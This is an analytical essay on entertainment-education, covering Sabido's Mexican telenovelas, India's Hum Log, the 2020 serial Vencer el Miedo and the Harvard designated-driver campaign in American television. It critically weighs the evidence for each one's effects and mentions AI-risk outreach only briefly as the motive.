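# Entertainment-education: from public health to climate outreach in Hollywood, and whether it suits AI risk

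## What entertainment-education is

Entertainment-education is the deliberate use of popular drama to change what audiences know, value or do. A health ministry, charity or university works with the makers of a soap opera, radio serial or sitcom on a plot in which a character much like the viewer signs up for a literacy class, for example, or starts using contraception. Brown and Singhal (1999), in *Entertainment-Education Media Strategies for Social Change*, estimate that about 75 projects were under way in more than 40 countries in 1997. They trace the use of radio back to *The Archers*, a BBC serial that began in 1951 and included advice on crops, pests and animal disease in its stories about a farming community. In the United States, people in the industry often prefer the term "social impact entertainment", since many producers do not like to think of themselves as educators.

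Environmental campaigners turned to Hollywood in the late 1980s because they were convinced that government action alone would not be enough and that popular television could change the habits and attitudes of millions. People worried about AI risk now look to those efforts because they also want many people to take a remote-sounding danger seriously. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm through misuse, loss of human control or failure.

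### The definition and its edges

Most writers start from a definition by the communication scholars Arvind Singhal and Everett Rogers. Folb and Rosenthal, who have both worked at Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters, use it in this form: someone purposefully designs a media message that both entertains and educates, in order to raise knowledge of an issue, create favourable attitudes, shift social norms (shared beliefs about what people do and what others approve of) and change behaviour. The word "purposefully" matters most in deciding what counts as entertainment-education, because it means someone must intend the lesson before the programme goes out.

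In 2021 Hua Wang and Singhal revised the definition. They describe a strategy that draws on storytelling and on theory from several disciplines, with partners working together from production through to monitoring and evaluation. They also add the aim of creating "enabling conditions" for lasting change in communities and whole societies as well as in individuals. The revision makes evaluation part of the method rather than an optional later step. More importantly, it requires a campaign to help make action possible, whereas the older definition could be met by making viewers want to act. Brown and Singhal describe a 1988 campaign in the Philippines that only partly did this. It used two hit songs to send teenagers to telephone hotlines for advice about sex. The hotlines took over 1,000 calls a week, but many listeners had no telephone, and many who called could not get through.

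Wang and Singhal also define entertainment-education more strictly. They do not count a programme that happens to deal with a health problem unless its makers built it on theory, however good their intentions. This definition would exclude much of Hollywood's contribution. Folb and Rosenthal say their own programme is not traditional entertainment-education, because they do not design shows from the outset. A looser definition, which requires only that a script be informed on purpose, covers both Mexican serials and American sitcoms and so allows a useful comparison between them.

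Entertainment-education is easy to confuse with related formats such as public service announcements. It puts the lesson into the plot, while an announcement sits outside the story, where viewers can see who is speaking and can stop watching. The two are often broadcast together. After an episode of the Indian serial *Hum Log* in which a police inspector lost his sight trying to save a child, a film star asked viewers to sign eye-donation cards. Practitioners call a closing message like this an epilogue. Brown and Singhal report that some 200,000 people signed eye and organ donation cards in the next two weeks. It is impossible to tell from the total how much of this response was due to the story and how much to the direct request.

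Entertainment-education differs from paid product placement in who stands to gain, the public or the seller, though outsiders mostly have to take the payer's word for that. A car maker pays to have its car in a chase scene and gains when the car sells. Public bodies have also paid to get themes into programmes, so payment alone doesn't separate the two. *Entertainment-education* (Reinermann, Lubjuhn and colleagues, 2014) describes arrangements in which a campaign and a producer share a budget for working a theme into an existing series. The Dutch environment ministry made such an arrangement for the comedy *Oppassen* between 1991 and 1993, hoping that households would throw less away.

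Entertainment-education is harder to distinguish from propaganda. Brown and Singhal observe that the strategy has flourished in countries where governments regard the media as a tool of development, and they ask, "Who will determine what is right for whom?" Miguel Sabido, the Mexican producer who turned the approach into a method, had a partial answer. Reinermann and colleagues write that he kept the values in a serial consistent with the country's constitution and laws, and had broadcasters, officials and sponsors sign an agreed list of those values to guide production. This is a decent safeguard against one faction slipping its own views into a soap opera, but a poor one where the laws themselves are unjust. Few people object to the lesson that adults can learn to read, but who chooses the message matters more when the audience is divided about the aim.

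Advocacy groups lobby writers to promote a position. Scores of them were doing so in Hollywood in the late 1990s, on issues including guns, addiction and disability. Folb and Rosenthal recall that some writers found the pressure overwhelming and began contacting the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for accurate information without an agenda. Hollywood, Health & Society grew out of those calls. Its staff say that they push no point of view and argue only for the science, but this is their own account, and it doesn't address how subjects are chosen. A funder who pays for nuclear weapons experts to meet screenwriters, as one did in 2015, has already decided that the subject deserves screen time.

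The definition also excludes influence that nobody planned. Women across Latin America enrolled in literacy and sewing classes after watching the Peruvian serial *Simplemente María*, although nobody had intended this. Good intentions without a partner don't meet the definition either. In 2007 and 2008 the producers of the Dutch soap *Goede Tijden, Slechte Tijden* wrote, on their own initiative, a storyline about Charlie, a young mother who changes her life for the climate after a television programme frightens her. She urges buses, water-saving showerheads and carbon certificates on everyone she knows, and demands so much so quickly that people stop taking her seriously. Reinermann and colleagues think that specialists working with the writers would have given her small, achievable steps. They cannot prove this, but the case gives an idea of what deliberate design should add.

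### The Fonz and his library card

The field's most popular anecdote, about a sitcom character's library card, is a good test of all this. In 1989 about 100 of Hollywood's rich and powerful met at the home of the television producer Norman Lear to launch the Environmental Media Association, which wanted to get environmental messages into shows and films. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Hollywood Effort for the Environment*, Lear said that a change in attitudes could start with "just a line of dialogue, an action". As a precedent, he said that the Fonz, the resident tough guy of *Happy Days*, had once taken out a library card on screen and thousands of inner-city youngsters had done the same.

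In the *Happy Days* episode broadcast on 27 September 1977, Fonzie takes his friend Richie to a library because it is a good place to meet girls. While there, he gets his first library card and lectures on the importance of reading. Snopes' *Did 'Happy Days' Promote a 500% Increase in Library Card Applications?* (2010) traces the story's history and identifies no campaign, partner organisation or stated educational aim behind the scene, although the lecture raises the possibility of one. Unless someone finds such evidence, the episode belongs with *Simplemente María* as an accidental case rather than entertainment-education.

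It is even more doubtful that the broadcast had any effect. In the usual version of the story, the American Library Association reported a 500 per cent rise in library cards among children aged 9 to 14. The earliest source Snopes could find for this was a newspaper article from September 1979, two years after the broadcast, in which the producer Garry Marshall explained why his show would now take on heavier subjects. He had an obvious reason to talk up the show's influence, though he may simply have believed the story. The association could find no such report in the library press, and added that only a few states kept reliable counts of cards. A guide from the association explains that federal statistics include a number for "registered users", but libraries may draw it from files last purged up to three years earlier, so it is poorly suited to detecting a rise among children in one particular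 autumn.

Lear's own claim was smaller than the legend. He may have been right, since a few thousand extra cards spread over the whole country would not have been visible in figures like these, but he had no way of knowing. The story's appeal to him is still easy to understand, because a child can ask for a library card the next afternoon at a library that already exists.

### Who controls the story

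Adding a line of dialogue is only one method. The Dutch researcher Martine Bouman ranks collaborations by how much say the campaigners have over the programme. Her scale, which Reinermann and colleagues set out, has several levels, but most of the well-known cases follow one of three models.

At its most involved, the campaign makes the programme itself, alone or with a broadcaster. Sabido's serials were made this way, as was *Chuyen Que Minh*, a 104-episode Vietnamese radio soap. A government plant-protection department produced it with a Ho Chi Minh City station in 2004 and 2005 to persuade rice farmers to use fewer chemicals. Reinermann and colleagues report that, in a survey of 600 farmers before and after the serial, insecticide spraying fell from 1.9 to 1.3 times a season. The fall cannot be attributed entirely to the drama, because quizzes, contests and visits from the actors took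 place at the same time. Makers of such a programme can build the whole plot around the lesson, but they also have to find an audience, which is difficult. In 1992 the Netherlands Heart Foundation helped to create *Villa Borghese*, a prime-time drama about a health farm. It drew half the viewers its backers had hoped for and did not get a second season.

In the second model, placement, the campaign asks for a line, a scene or a subplot in a show that someone else makes. The Harvard School of Public Health did this with the designated driver, the person in a group who agrees not to drink. HuffPost's *The Designated Driver Campaign* dates the launch to late 1988 and lists all the major studios and the three big networks as participants. The campaign reaches the show's audience free of charge, but the request has to be small, and gatekeepers can turn it down. These are the people who can approve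 or block a storyline, such as showrunners (the head writers who run series), studio heads and network executives. Lear's association courted them from the start. "Studio and network executives set a climate for approval", said Andy Spahn, who was about to run the association.

Consultation, the third model, gives the campaign the least control. Writers come with questions, the campaign finds them experts and facts for free, and the writers decide what to do with the answers. Hollywood, Health & Society is the standard example. Folb and Rosenthal describe the attraction as going where the audiences already are. The drawback is that a writer may bend the expert's fact for a joke or drop it when the episode runs long.

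### Why a story might persuade

The oldest explanation is observational learning, the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how people learn behaviour by watching what happens to others who try it. A viewer who sees how a character enrols in a class, and whether she ends up better off or humiliated, learns the steps and something about how likely they are to work, without taking any risk herself. In Bandura's best-known experiments, children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable toy called a Bobo doll tended to attack it too. According to Hollywood, Health & Society's *A Conversation*, the finding was that people learn behaviour as effectively from televised models as from real ones. That may be true of imitation in a laboratory, but hitting a doll shortly after seeing someone else do it is very different from going to a clinic.

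To explain why viewers would lower their guard, which observational learning does not, researchers point to transportation, a viewer's absorption in a story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe it as an experiential state of immersion. Absorbed viewers have little attention left for arguing with the story, and little wish to, since arguing would spoil their enjoyment. The story may also leave images and feelings that return when the subject comes up again. Researchers usually measure transportation by questionnaire, asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". Those who score high tend to move closer to the beliefs a story implies, though people who already half agreed may also become absorbed more easily. If persuasion depends on transportation, Lear's single line of dialogue looks rather weak, because one line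 is too short to absorb a viewer. It would have to work in some other way, perhaps by letting viewers notice that a familiar character treats the act as normal.

Familiarity comes in two forms. Identification means seeing events through a character's eyes and wanting what she wants. Parasocial interaction is a viewer's one-sided sense of friendship with a character. A viewer who identifies with a heroine shares her fears, while one who feels like her friend may see the danger before she does and want to warn her. The two overlap in practice, and researchers have not settled where to draw the line. Parasocial friendships take time to form, so long serials suit them better than single episodes. They can also make awkward subjects easier. Brown and Singhal note that a soap opera character can talk openly about family planning where a real friend might hesitate. But producers cannot dictate which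 characters the audience will like, and Reinermann and colleagues concede that viewers have not always identified with the intended ones.

If a programme has any effect, much of it may come later, through conversations with other people. Reviewing earlier evaluations, Reinermann and colleagues judge that most programmes have modest direct effects and that the conversations they start can matter much more. They describe the Indian village of Lutsaan, where members of radio clubs met to hear the 1998 environmental serial *Yeh Kahan Aa Gaye Hum*, discussed each episode, and decided together to plant trees and manage their waste better. The researchers say such a strong response to a radio drama is highly unusual in rural India.

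## The Sabido method: serials built to model a change

The Peruvian serial *Simplemente María*, which began in 1969, follows María, a poor young migrant to the city who works her way up with a Singer sewing machine. By the end she is a successful fashion designer, married to her former teacher. According to *Reconstructing the Story of 'Simplemente María'*, many people regard the serial as the most popular programme in the history of Peruvian television. Rogers and Singhal (1989), in *Estrategias de Educación Entretenimiento*, report that enrolment in sewing classes and Singer's sales both jumped wherever the serial was shown, but they give no sales figures. Singer gave the leading actress a gold sewing machine.

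Miguel Sabido, a theatre director who made serials for Televisa, Mexico's largest commercial network, studied this response. He already knew that telenovelas, Latin American soap operas with a fixed number of episodes, could handle serious subjects. From 1967 he had made several about Mexican history, including the French invasion and the writing of the constitution, and they had kept their audiences. *Simplemente María* suggested that viewers would also do what a heroine did. Sabido wanted to produce that response deliberately, for an act he had chosen in advance.

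### Building *Ven Conmigo*

Sabido's first full attempt was *Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me"), which Televisa broadcast in 1975 and 1976. Mexico's adult literacy campaign was struggling at the time. It offered free reading materials, but people weren't picking them up (The World, 2013). Sabido had to work out why, and then get them to take the materials. *Soap Operas for Social Change to Prevent HIV/AIDS* (Barker and Sabido, 2005), a training guide to the method, lists audience research as the first of eight steps, before any writing.

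The next step is the moral framework, the signed list of agreed values. For *Ven Conmigo* it rested on one sentence, "it is good that adults go back to school". In a 2021 account of his career, Sabido calls reaching this agreement the most difficult part of his work. Agreement was easiest to reach on literacy and hardest on family planning, especially in countries that Spain had colonised.

Sabido then needed a testable hypothesis. He plans a project in three columns: the theory and the effect he expects, the production and directing techniques that should bring it about, and the research that will show whether it happened. For *Ven Conmigo* the hypothesis was, in effect, that viewers who saw adults like themselves go back to class and benefit from it would enrol too. He had tried the scheme on a smaller scale in 1967, with a cheap magazine, sold on supermarket racks, meant to send poor city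 readers to public clinics. He says that attendance rose significantly but gives no numbers. In principle, at least, he is strict about the third column, writing that without proof such efforts are "just good intentions or wishful thinking".

The theory of tones, in the second column, is the part of the method that is most Sabido's own. While directing student plays, he noticed that an actress could change the mood of a scene by shifting what he calls her energy from one part of her body to another. Energy behind the eyes gives an intellectual tone, as with Meryl Streep in *The Devil Wears Prada*. Energy at the base of the neck gives an emotional tone, as with Streep in *Sophie's Choice*. Energy lower in the body produces "reptilian" tones such as terror or lust, and his example is Janet Leigh in the shower scene of *Psycho*. According to the theory, a director can choose the effect on the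 audience by strengthening one tone and weakening another.

The anatomy is fanciful, and Sabido offers little support for it beyond a theatre prize and the success of his own productions. It makes more sense as advice to directors, because a literacy lesson in a purely intellectual tone is a lecture, which people do not watch telenovelas to hear. Later practitioners can use the method without the theory. *Overcome the Fear (Vencer el Miedo)* (Montoya, Plant and colleagues, 2022) bases the method on Bandura's work and on narrative transportation, and leaves out the tones.

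Bandura's research gave Sabido a reason to expect viewers to imitate characters. Bandura told The World that Sabido telephoned to explain that he had extracted about six principles from the research and was already using them. In a Sabido serial, positive characters live by the chosen value and do well, while negative characters reject it and suffer. Transitional characters start out undecided and move step by step to the new behaviour, so that viewers can follow their example. In the plot cycle that Montoya and colleagues describe, an event forces a transitional character to make a choice, and the positive and negative characters each try to influence it. The character then decides and faces the consequences, and a bad choice brings trouble. The cycle repeats until the character's change is permanent.

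*Ven Conmigo* followed adults enrolled in a literacy class and had good and bad role models of this sort. In an invented example of such a story, a labourer gets a letter from his son's school and can't read it. A neighbour offers to take him to her class, but a drinking companion laughs. He stays at home, never learns what the letter said, and the boy loses his place. Some weeks later another letter comes, and the labourer has another chance.

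A plot like this needs time, which is one reason Sabido worked in serials. *Ven Conmigo* ran for 280 half-hour episodes, five a week, so a transitional character could fail several times over a little more than a year. A long run also leaves room for entertainment. Barker and Sabido recommend giving it about 70 per cent of the story, with two plots meant to keep people watching, through romance or a rise from rags to riches, and a third that carries the social content. If *Ven Conmigo* kept to that split, literacy had about 42 hours of screen time and entertainment had 98.

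Viewers who have decided to change still need to know where to go. The day after one episode mentioned the national centre that gave out free literacy booklets, 25,000 people went there, according to *The theory heard around the world*. Rogers and Singhal date the regular epilogue to the late 1970s, so it may have grown out of experiences like this one.

Measurement, the third column, was possible because Televisa's chief executive, Emilio Azcárraga Milmo, paid for research on attitudes and behaviour as well as on ratings. *Ven Conmigo* drew more viewers than Televisa's other serials, so the literacy plot had evidently not put them off. It is harder to say how many viewers enrolled in classes because of it.

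### What the enrolment figures count

Sabido writes that more than half a million people enrolled in the National Plan of Adult Education. Rogers and Singhal report that nearly a million illiterate people enrolled, a 63 per cent rise on the year before. *Ven Conmigo*, a short online entry from The Communication Initiative, gives the same percentage but a total of over 800,000, and qualifies the claim with "is said to have". *The theory heard around the world* reports nine times as many new enrolments as in the previous year.

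These figures can't all describe the same quantity. If 800,000 was a 63 per cent increase on the year before, about 490,000 people had enrolled that earlier year and the rise was about 310,000. If it was a ninefold increase, only about 90,000 had enrolled the year before. Both increases could be right if one counts everyone in the classes and the other only newcomers, but none of the accounts is detailed enough to tell. Sabido's half million might be a stricter count or a cautious round number.

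None of these writers says where the enrolment numbers come from either. They most likely came from Televisa. Rogers and Singhal cite a 1981 publication by Televisa's institute for communication research on the network's earlier serials. In the same year an Institute for Communications Research in Mexico City, apparently the same body, issued a conference paper by Sabido on using soap operas to reinforce social values. GiveWell (2012), an American charity evaluator, listed that paper among the sources it could not obtain. The institute presumably got its totals from the education authorities, which would make them more reliable than a survey of attitudes, but the broadcaster and the serial's creator still chose which totals to publish.

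Whatever the right number is, it counts people who signed up and doesn't show how many stayed or learned to read. It also compares one year with the next, so it can't separate the serial's effect from that of other changes, such as new classes opening. The 25,000 people who came to the booklet centre are a much smaller group but better evidence, because they came the day after hearing about it in a broadcast. But nobody knows how many would have come after an ordinary announcement.

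### *Acompáñame* and Mexico's population

Sabido then took on a harder subject, family planning. *Acompáñame* ("Come Along with Me") ran on weekdays for nine months in 1977 and 1978 and promoted the value "it is good that families plan their lives". *Television and Fertility* (Basten, 2010) reproduces a summary of the plot. Three sisters grow up happily together and then marry. Amanda, a professional, has three planned children and a harmonious home, until she learns that her husband has terminal cancer. Esperanza does not believe in contraception, has more children than her husband's salary can support, and ends up with them in a run-down shack, where several seem headed for crime. Raquel, who is rich and spoiled, refuses to have more than one son because she fears for her figure, and the boy grows up unloved. Her story at least keeps the serial from teaching that fewer children are always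 better.

The figures reported for the year of the broadcast look impressive. More than 560,000 women enrolled in family planning clinics, an increase of 33 per cent, after a fall of 1 per cent the year before. Contraceptive sales grew by 23 per cent, against 7 per cent the year before. Calls to the national family planning office went from none to about 500 a month, and more than 2,000 women registered as volunteers, as the serial had suggested. Basten took these figures from Population Media Center, an American charity that makes serials by Sabido's method. The charity's source was a 1981 report for the Mexican Institute for Communication Research, so these figures probably came from Televisa again.

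Admirers of the serial tend to quote the half-million figure, but that is the total for the year. The total rose by 33 per cent to 560,000, an increase of about 140,000 women, and the serial can't be credited with all of them. Rogers and Singhal, who give nearly the same figures, say that *Acompáñame* persuaded people "together with other factors". Some of those factors were part of Sabido's own campaign, which also included a radio drama, brochures and a daily segment in a variety show, but the largest was the Mexican state.

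For decades Mexican governments had wanted a bigger population, and a 1947 law had banned the sale of contraceptives. Policy reversed in 1973 and 1974. Advertising contraceptives became legal in 1973, the government had to offer free birth control services from January 1974, and that December the constitution gained a right to decide the size of one's family (The Eye Huatulco, *Planning the Mexican Family*, 2014). A new population office ran its own campaign, including a commercial in which celebrities warned that overpopulation would leave less for everyone (Texas Public Radio, 2018). *Vámonos haciendo menos* (roughly "let's become fewer"; Gaytán Villalpando and Serrano Arias, 2025) places the national family planning project under President Luis Echeverría, who left office in 1976, before *Acompáñame* went on air. His successor, José López Portillo, expanded family planning through the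 rural health service and the social security institute until 1982, while Televisa was showing Sabido's family planning serials.

Sabido mentions none of this when he reports that population growth fell from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent in five years, a fall later called the Mexican demographic miracle. Basten gives a decline of 34 per cent over the whole run of serials in the 1970s and 1980s. This is probably the same statistic applied to a different period, since a drop from 3.7 to 2.4 is a decline of 35 per cent. The strongest testimony for the serials comes from Thomas Donnelly, who worked in Mexico for the United States Agency for International Development until 1983. He said that people all over the country named the soap operas when asked why they had decided to plan their families, and he called the serials the most powerful single contribution to Mexico's success. But this is one official's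 impression, and it reached Basten through Population Media Center.

The timing of the fall in growth fits the clinics at least as well as the serials. Ramírez-García (2020) quotes an estimate that by 1982 about 20 per cent of Mexican women in their thirties had been sterilised and another 30 per cent were using some other method. A serial may persuade a woman to ask for sterilisation, but somebody has to provide it, and when a state starts offering it free, some women will accept without any encouragement from television. Fertility can also fall a long way without serials of this kind. In Brazil it went from over six children per woman in 1960 to below two, and Basten notes that the country's telenovelas did not explicitly address family planning. They did show many small, prosperous families, however, so Brazil is not a clean comparison. Sabido's serials plausibly sped up the use of services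 that the Mexican state had just begun to provide, but there is no good reason to credit them with most of the fall in growth.

### India and the spread of the method

The method spread abroad because of the demographic claim, whether or not that claim was sound. David Poindexter, who ran a New York non-profit called Population Communications International, brought Sabido to India to meet the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, who asked him to train the country's leading television producers. This led to *Hum Log* ("We People"), the serial with the eye-donation appeal. Its 156 episodes ran for 17 months in 1984 and 1985, and its audience reached 90 per cent in northern India.

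The Indian producers used only part of what Sabido taught. Basten relays criticisms that they did too little research beforehand, did not coordinate with health agencies and voluntary groups, and began with a hard sell on family planning, which goes against the method. The message about women was also muddled, because female characters took jobs only when the work did not conflict with their duties at home. The producers did emphasize the epilogue, in which the famous film actor Ashok Kumar summed up each episode's lesson in under a minute. He also gave an address for letters, and viewers sent more than 400,000.

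Researchers who examined 500 of the letters judged that the serial had influenced 92 per cent of the writers in a socially desirable direction, and that 7 per cent had changed their behaviour. People who write to a soap opera are among its keenest viewers, so the share in the whole audience was almost certainly lower. Rogers and Singhal, who evaluated *Hum Log*, expect a programme of this kind to change the attitudes or behaviour of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of those it reaches, and fewer still to sustain the change. With an average audience of 50 million, even 1 per cent is half a million people. Some of the influence was unintended, since 53 per cent of respondents believed in copying the good characters but 23 per cent believed in copying the bad ones.

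*Hum Log* led Kenyan broadcasters to make their own family planning serial, *Tushauriane* ("Let's Discuss"), in 1987. After Azcárraga died in 1997, Televisa's new managers turned down three serials that Sabido proposed, and he resigned. By then others were using the method. Population Media Center started in 1998 to take it to countries where it had not yet been used, and producers have since adapted it to HIV, the status of women and the environment.

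The evidence grew more slowly than the number of serials. GiveWell found more than 20 studies of radio and television soap operas in developing countries, but most only compared listeners with non-listeners or attitudes before and after a broadcast. A radio serial in Tanzania allowed a better test because one region did not receive it for the first two years.

### *Vencer el Miedo*

In 2020 the method returned to Televisa, the network where it had begun. Televisa and Population Media Center co-produced *Vencer el Miedo* ("Overcome the Fear"), a 47-episode serial about four women of different ages. It ran on weeknights from 20 January to 22 March and averaged 3.5 million viewers. Its makers hoped to reduce unplanned teenage pregnancies.

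Montoya and colleagues describe the preparation, which began in 2015 with a review of pregnancy statistics. Researchers interviewed 11 people from government bodies and charities and held 18 focus groups with 155 young people. They asked the groups about contraception and about the heroes and villains in their lives, which gave the writers material for positive and negative characters. Thirty participants sent in captioned photographs of their homes, schools and friends so the sets and clothes would look right. Advisers from the National Population Council, Catholics for the Right to Decide and other organisations checked the scripts. MexFam, a family planning charity with 85 service points, ran a hotline called OrientaSex, and cast members gave its number in a 20-second epilogue after every episode.

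The main transitional character is Marcela. Her boyfriend, Rommel, manipulates her into committing a crime, and she spends three years in juvenile detention. After her release at 18, he talks her into sex without a condom. She misses a period, he blames her, and a clinic finds that she is not pregnant but has chlamydia. A doctor advises her to use a condom together with a second method, which health workers call dual contraception, and she eventually leaves him. Her brother Lorenzo's story is aimed at parents in the audience. He does not know how to talk to his 13-year-old daughter about sex, and his fiancée makes him more afraid, until he forbids the girl to go anywhere except school. He loses her trust, then sees his mistake and earns her trust back.

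To find out whether viewers followed these examples, Montoya and colleagues surveyed 1,640 adolescents and 820 parents in Mexico's five largest metropolitan areas during the seven weeks after the finale. They used quotas so that about half of each group were viewers, people who had watched at least two episodes a week. They report the differences between viewers and non-viewers as odds ratios. The odds of an act are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not, and a ratio of 1 means viewers and non-viewers had the same odds.

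| Act in the last three months, unless noted | Odds ratio, viewers against non-viewers |
|---|---|
| Parent talked with child about sex | 1.69 |
| Parent talked with child about contraceptive methods | 1.46 |
| Parent talked with child about condoms | 1.57 |
| Parent talked with child about abstinence | 1.57 |
| Parent talked with child about unhealthy relationships | no significant difference |
| Adolescent looked for information on contraception | 1.67 |
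| Adolescent looked for information on unhealthy relationships | 1.56 |
| Adolescent used a contraceptive other than condoms | 1.75 |
| Adolescent used dual contraception | 1.77 |
| Adolescent used a condom at last sex | no significant difference |

Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. Population Media Center's *Case Study* reports that 62.4 per cent of parents who watched talked to their children about sex, against 43.9 per cent of those who didn't, and describes viewers as 1.7 times more likely to have done so. By those percentages, they were 1.4 times as likely. The contraception results are less certain than those on conversation. Only about 490 of the adolescents had had sex in the previous three months, and for dual contraception the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.02, practically no difference, to 3.05. Montoya and colleagues suggest that condom use did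 not differ because it was already high, at about 80 per cent of sexually active respondents.

A more serious problem is selection bias, which arises because people who choose to watch a show already differ from those who don't. A mother who is comfortable talking about sex may be happier to have this serial on in the living room. Nobody interviewed these families before the broadcast, so the survey can't show whether the watching or the talking came first. Montoya and colleagues adjusted for age, class and other characteristics, and they acknowledge that the design does not establish cause. The raw percentages for talking about sex give an odds ratio of about 2.1. If they come from the same question, the adjustment lowered that ratio to 1.69, and adjusting for differences the researchers hadn't measured could lower it further. A minor concern is that one of the researchers, Kriss Barker,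 edited the method's training guide with Sabido.

In *Drama, Intrigue, and Discussion*, Suresh, Walter and colleagues (2022) avoided comparing viewers with non-viewers by surveying only viewers, 491 young people and 223 parents. The young people who watched most were more likely to look for information about contraceptives. Leaving out non-viewers helps less than it might, because people also choose how much to watch.

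Another way is to ask viewers the same questions before and after. Population Media Center has published before-and-after figures for a later Televisa serial, *Papás por Conveniencia* ("Family of Convenience"), which began in October 2024. Peluso (2025), in *The Impact*, reports that among girls aged 15 to 19 who watched, the share who intended to use a condom rose from 57.9 to 79.5 per cent. The change is large, but he gives no figure for girls who did not watch, and those who said they intended to use a condom may not do so.

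The hotline offered a better test, because it recorded what people did and when. *From Watching to Calling* (2023) analysed 11,878 calls to OrientaSex as an interrupted time series, checking whether the number of calls shifted after key moments in the plot. Calls increased when transitional characters were working through decisions about reproductive health, according to Population Media Center's summary in *The Evidence* (2023), and the response was strongest among women, younger people and people with partners. Sabido's theory predicts this pattern, since those callers had the most in common with the characters.

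Selection bias can't easily explain this pattern, because the comparison is between episodes, not between viewers and non-viewers. The epilogue alone can't easily explain it either, since the phone number appeared after every episode but calls rose more after some than others. The decisive scenes may have drawn bigger audiences, or the closing message may have been more pointed on those nights. The total number of calls is also uncertain. Population Media Center's *The Impact of PMC's Vencer el Miedo* (2020) gives an average of 2,868 calls a week, or about 25,800 over nine weeks, more than twice the number the researchers analysed. They may have used only part of the records, or the average may come from the busiest weeks.

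## The designated driver: a social norm placed in existing shows

Sabido had 280 episodes of his own to persuade viewers to take a literacy class. The Harvard Alcohol Project, which worked with American television from 1988 to 1992, instead asked the writers of existing shows to add a line or two encouraging groups of drinkers to choose a designated driver. Deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by a quarter in those four years. By 1999 The American Prospect, a political magazine, was calling the campaign "an unqualified success" and the model for other advocacy groups. But it is hard to say how much of the fall in deaths was due to Hollywood.

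### From a Boston newsroom to the networks

In 1985 a drunk driver killed Dennis Kauff, a reporter at the Boston station WBZ-TV, and local journalists were furious. Jay Winsten, who directed the Center for Health Communication at the Harvard School of Public Health, worked with WBZ anchor John Henning to help bring them together with judges, lawyers and scientists at a series of working lunches. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Life of the party*, the Boston press then kept the subject in the news until the state legislature passed tough new penalties for drunk driving.

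The lunches also led to a pilot in 1986, when WBZ and more than 200 Massachusetts restaurants sponsored one of the first designated-driver programmes in the country. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Alcohol Project* (1988), waiters explained the idea to customers and gave free soft drinks to anyone who agreed to stay sober and drive friends home. The practice came from Scandinavia, and Winsten's centre studied how it worked there before trying to spread it in the United States.

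The idea appealed to campaigners partly because threats had not worked. Earlier advertisements had told drivers that they would get caught, but the police caught very few. Atkin's *Mass Communication Effects on Drinking and Driving*, a paper for a 1988 workshop held by the Surgeon General, reports surveys in which the typical driver put the chance of being arrested during an evening of drunk driving at 1 in 100. According to police figures, it was 1 in 2,000, so publicizing the real odds would have made arrest seem less likely than drivers already believed.

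Choosing a driver was also easier than giving up drink. In a 1987 Gallup poll, about 91 per cent of Americans supported the idea and 78 per cent said they would take a turn now and then. Winsten told The Harvard Crimson that he wanted to "add momentum to changes that are already beginning to occur". Building on existing support was sensible, but it makes the campaign's own effect harder to isolate, since some of those changes would have continued without it.

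The advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, working for the project for free, found that young adults often saw the designated driver as a "repressive parental figure". It advised the networks to show someone cool who could enjoy a party. Winsten's own focus groups had similar results, and the campaign's slogan became "The Designated Driver is the Life of the Party".

Three foundations gave the project $1 million over three years. Harvard announced it in December 1987 with plans for film scripts, celebrity spokesmen and paid prime-time commercials, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. In the end, the networks donated the airtime, and most of the work in Hollywood went into television scripts.

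### An earlier attempt to change drinking on television

The researchers Warren Breed and James De Foe had already tried to change how television showed alcohol. They went through scripts with a show's staff and looked for drinks the story didn't need, an approach Atkin calls cooperative consultation. The National Academies' *Drinking and the Mass Media* lists *M\*A\*S\*H*, *The Jeffersons*, *All in the Family* and *One Day at a Time* among the shows they worked with. Their research also fed into a white paper by a caucus of Hollywood producers, writers and directors, who had lost several colleagues in alcohol-related accidents. In the paper, the caucus asked whether any of its members had "unwittingly glorified the casual use of alcohol". It suggested giving characters other drinks where possible and showing some disapproval when they drank heavily.

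Breed and De Foe's method looks much like the consultation that Hollywood, Health & Society later offered. Atkin reports that writers and producers became more sensitive to how they portrayed drinking, but he finds no convincing evidence that they showed much less of it. Researchers' counts of drinks in prime time rose from 4.8 an hour in 1976 to 8.7 in 1981 and 10.6 in 1984. Those averages cover all of prime time, so they could hide an improvement in the few shows that took part. The last count also came only about two years after Breed and De Foe published their work.

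Breed and De Foe may have had difficulty partly because they were asking writers to give up a useful device in scene after scene. A drink gives an actor something to do with his hands and shows the audience that the working day is over. Harvard let the characters keep drinking and asked only that someone occasionally mention the drive home.

### A line or two of dialogue

Grant Tinker, a respected producer and former chairman of NBC, introduced Winsten to the industry, and over six months Winsten met more than 250 writers, producers and executives. Thirteen studios agreed to encourage their writers to include designated drivers in their shows. These studios made 70 per cent of prime-time network entertainment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program*. Winsten said in 2010 that with one friend at each of the three networks, the project could reach 75 per cent of the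 public, but that the spread of new media had since ended that model.

He asked for very little, such as a guest arriving at a party and turning down a drink with "No thanks, I'm driving", or a couple discussing who was driving that night. Even so, some writers objected to losing creative control. Tinker recalled that they reacted "as though we were slipping some message about Communism". Harvard's staff were careful to ask and never demand, and the board of the Writers Guild of America, West endorsed the project unanimously.

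Getting a promise from a busy writer was easier than getting a line on air. *Harvard Alcohol Project*, an account by Winsten's own school, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how the campaign kept reminding people after the meetings, with billboards on Sunset Strip, aerial advertising over Malibu's beaches, and posters and table cards for the studios' holiday parties. Some writers became so careful that they cut alcohol from their scripts altogether, which Winsten called a "halo effect". Breed and De Foe would have welcomed this, but characters in a story without alcohol have no reason to mention who is driving.

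By December 1988 *Wiseguy*, *Hunter* and *Tattinger's* had broadcast such lines, and the makers of 15 more shows had promised to. Over four seasons more than 160 prime-time programmes carried the message. Only 25 episodes made it their main subject, so the great majority gave it a scene, a subplot or a remark.

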